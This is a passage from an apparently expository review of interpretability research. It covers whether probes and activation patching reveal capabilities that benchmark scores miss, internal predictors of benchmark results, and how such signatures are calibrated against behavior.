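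The extra knowledge had limited practical use. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates.

### Constraints that models represent but may not use

When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most leading models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied 100 situations where an obvious cue conflicts with an unstated requirement. They wrote four versions of each situation: the original, one where the requirement no longer applied, one that stated the requirement, and one with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

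The second version showed that some scores were misleading. Llama-4 got 79% right when the requirement applied but only 51% when it didn't, so part of its success came from favoring the cautious answer in both cases. Seven of the 14 models showed this bias, and two others tended to overlook the requirement.

Li and colleagues trained probes on two open models to detect whether the requirement applied. The probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, but their readings correlated only weakly with the models' answers. The researchers then copied an activation from a run on the version that stated the requirement into a run on the original. In Qwen, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 590. It had little effect where the requirement didn't apply, so it's less likely that the activation simply carried the answer across. In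 GPT-OSS, the same change had almost no effect.

This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. GPT-OSS got 76.5% of the original questions right, so it often did take the requirement into account. Li and colleagues changed one layer at a time and acknowledge that changing several at once might have worked. The probe may also have learned less than its accuracy suggests. Removing a requirement means rewording the situation, so the probe could have picked up wording common to many of the rewritten versions.

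### Whether unused information is a capability

Unused information counts toward a capability only if the model could use it under some condition. GPT-OSS meets this standard for the hidden requirements. Stating the requirement raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%, while adding the irrelevant sentence lowered it to 69.4%. The model can apply a stated requirement but is less able to identify it unprompted.

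Gemma's case is more doubtful. It rarely answered the question about the bus correctly, and when asked to judge the candidates, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. Only the probe distinguished them, so on this evidence the ability to pick the right company belongs to Gemma and the probe together. A model can contain the information needed to answer a question without being able to answer it.

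A defender could reply that no one has yet found the condition that would bring out the answer. Researchers could test this by briefly training Gemma on questions about other companies. If Gemma then named the manufacturer of the B58, the fact must already have been in its weights, because the training didn't supply it. If Gemma could name the manufacturer only after seeing the answer in training, the training would have taught it the fact.

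The clock network is the strongest candidate for an ability that scores miss. As its jump approached, the network had a method that worked increasingly well on its own, but the memorized solution interfered with it, much as packing masks a glass's fragility. Researchers removed the interference without giving the network the answer to any sum. They did choose which frequencies to keep, but that choice wasn't enough to produce correct answers, since restricted loss stayed high while the network was still memorizing.

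### Predicting benchmark results from inside

Several papers from 2026 use internal measurements to predict ordinary benchmark results. *ABLE* (2026) represents each model by a list of numbers derived from how strongly parts of its input influence its output. It fits a simple statistical model relating these numbers to benchmark scores for all the models but one, then predicts the score of the model left out. On five benchmarks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.81 and 0.89. Removing benchmark questions from the texts used to build the representations changed the correlation by at most 0.024. The method is better at ranking models than at estimating exact scores. If the set included several versions of one base model, the method may have succeeded partly by detecting which models were related.

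*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) predicts which problems a partly trained model will solve. Its score is the probability that a solved problem gets a higher prediction than an unsolved one, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from training loss scored 0.580, and a linear probe scored 0.581. The paper's own probe, a more complex network, averaged 0.789, which is high enough to help decide which checkpoints to test but too low to replace testing.

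Internal measurements can also distinguish between models that score similarly on benchmarks. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with similar accuracy differed widely in how uncertain their predictions were and how their activations were arranged. It suggests some of these models are more fragile than their accuracy implies. The evidence for this would be stronger if the models with worse profiles later failed more often on new tests.

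### Calibration against behavior

All these methods face a calibration problem. Researchers trust an internal signature because it agrees with behavior, but they want to use it where behavioral evidence is missing or misleading. A signature fitted to benchmark scores reproduces their errors. If some models had memorized the answers to a benchmark, *ABLE* would learn to predict high scores for similar models.

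Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model answered correctly, assuming that a model probably knows what it gets right. They then applied the probe to answers that the model never gave. This works if a model represents the truth of an answer the same way whether or not it can produce that answer, which nobody has established.

A link that fits the first set of cases well may not hold elsewhere, as Howe's false alarms showed. In Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, an even more impressive internal measure seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but it failed a test that Howe had specified in advance. It turned out to be responding largely to changes the researchers had made to the training procedure.

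The clock measures depend on behavior in a different way. Restricted loss is a test score for an edited network. It can be trusted because it rests on an account of how the network computes sums, which Nanda and colleagues checked against the weights and by ablation, so they didn't need to fit the measure to earlier scores. Where no such account exists, researchers can still compare internal measures with one another, as thermometer makers compared thermometers before physicists knew what heat was.

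### When the signature and the score disagree

Researchers have the best reason to trust a signature over a score when they know the algorithm, because they can then explain why the signature should track the capability and what else could produce the same reading. Howe knew that a previous-token head has uses besides copying, so he could build a language that exposed the weakness of his alarm. For most capabilities of large models, researchers don't know enough to design such a test.

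Causal tests can partly make up for this. In the study by Li and colleagues, both probes read the requirement accurately, but changing the activation corrected the answer only in Qwen. If Qwen answered wrongly while its probe indicated that the requirement applied, an evaluator would have some reason to think the model had failed to use the information. The same reading from GPT-OSS would not support that conclusion.

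A signature may depend on quirks of the network where researchers found it, and Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often study a circuit at only one point in training. Researchers should therefore test a signature on new models and tasks, and on models they know lack the capability. The 14 models in the car-wash study would be a reasonable start, but Li and colleagues probed and patched only two of them.

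A low reading is weaker evidence than a high one that has passed these checks, because the model may lack the capability or may use another mechanism, as larger models seem to do for few-shot learning. An evaluator who doesn't find the known circuit behind a dangerous ability therefore can't conclude that the model is safe. She would still need behavioral evidence, perhaps from the safer tasks with a similar structure that Voudouris and colleagues recommend.
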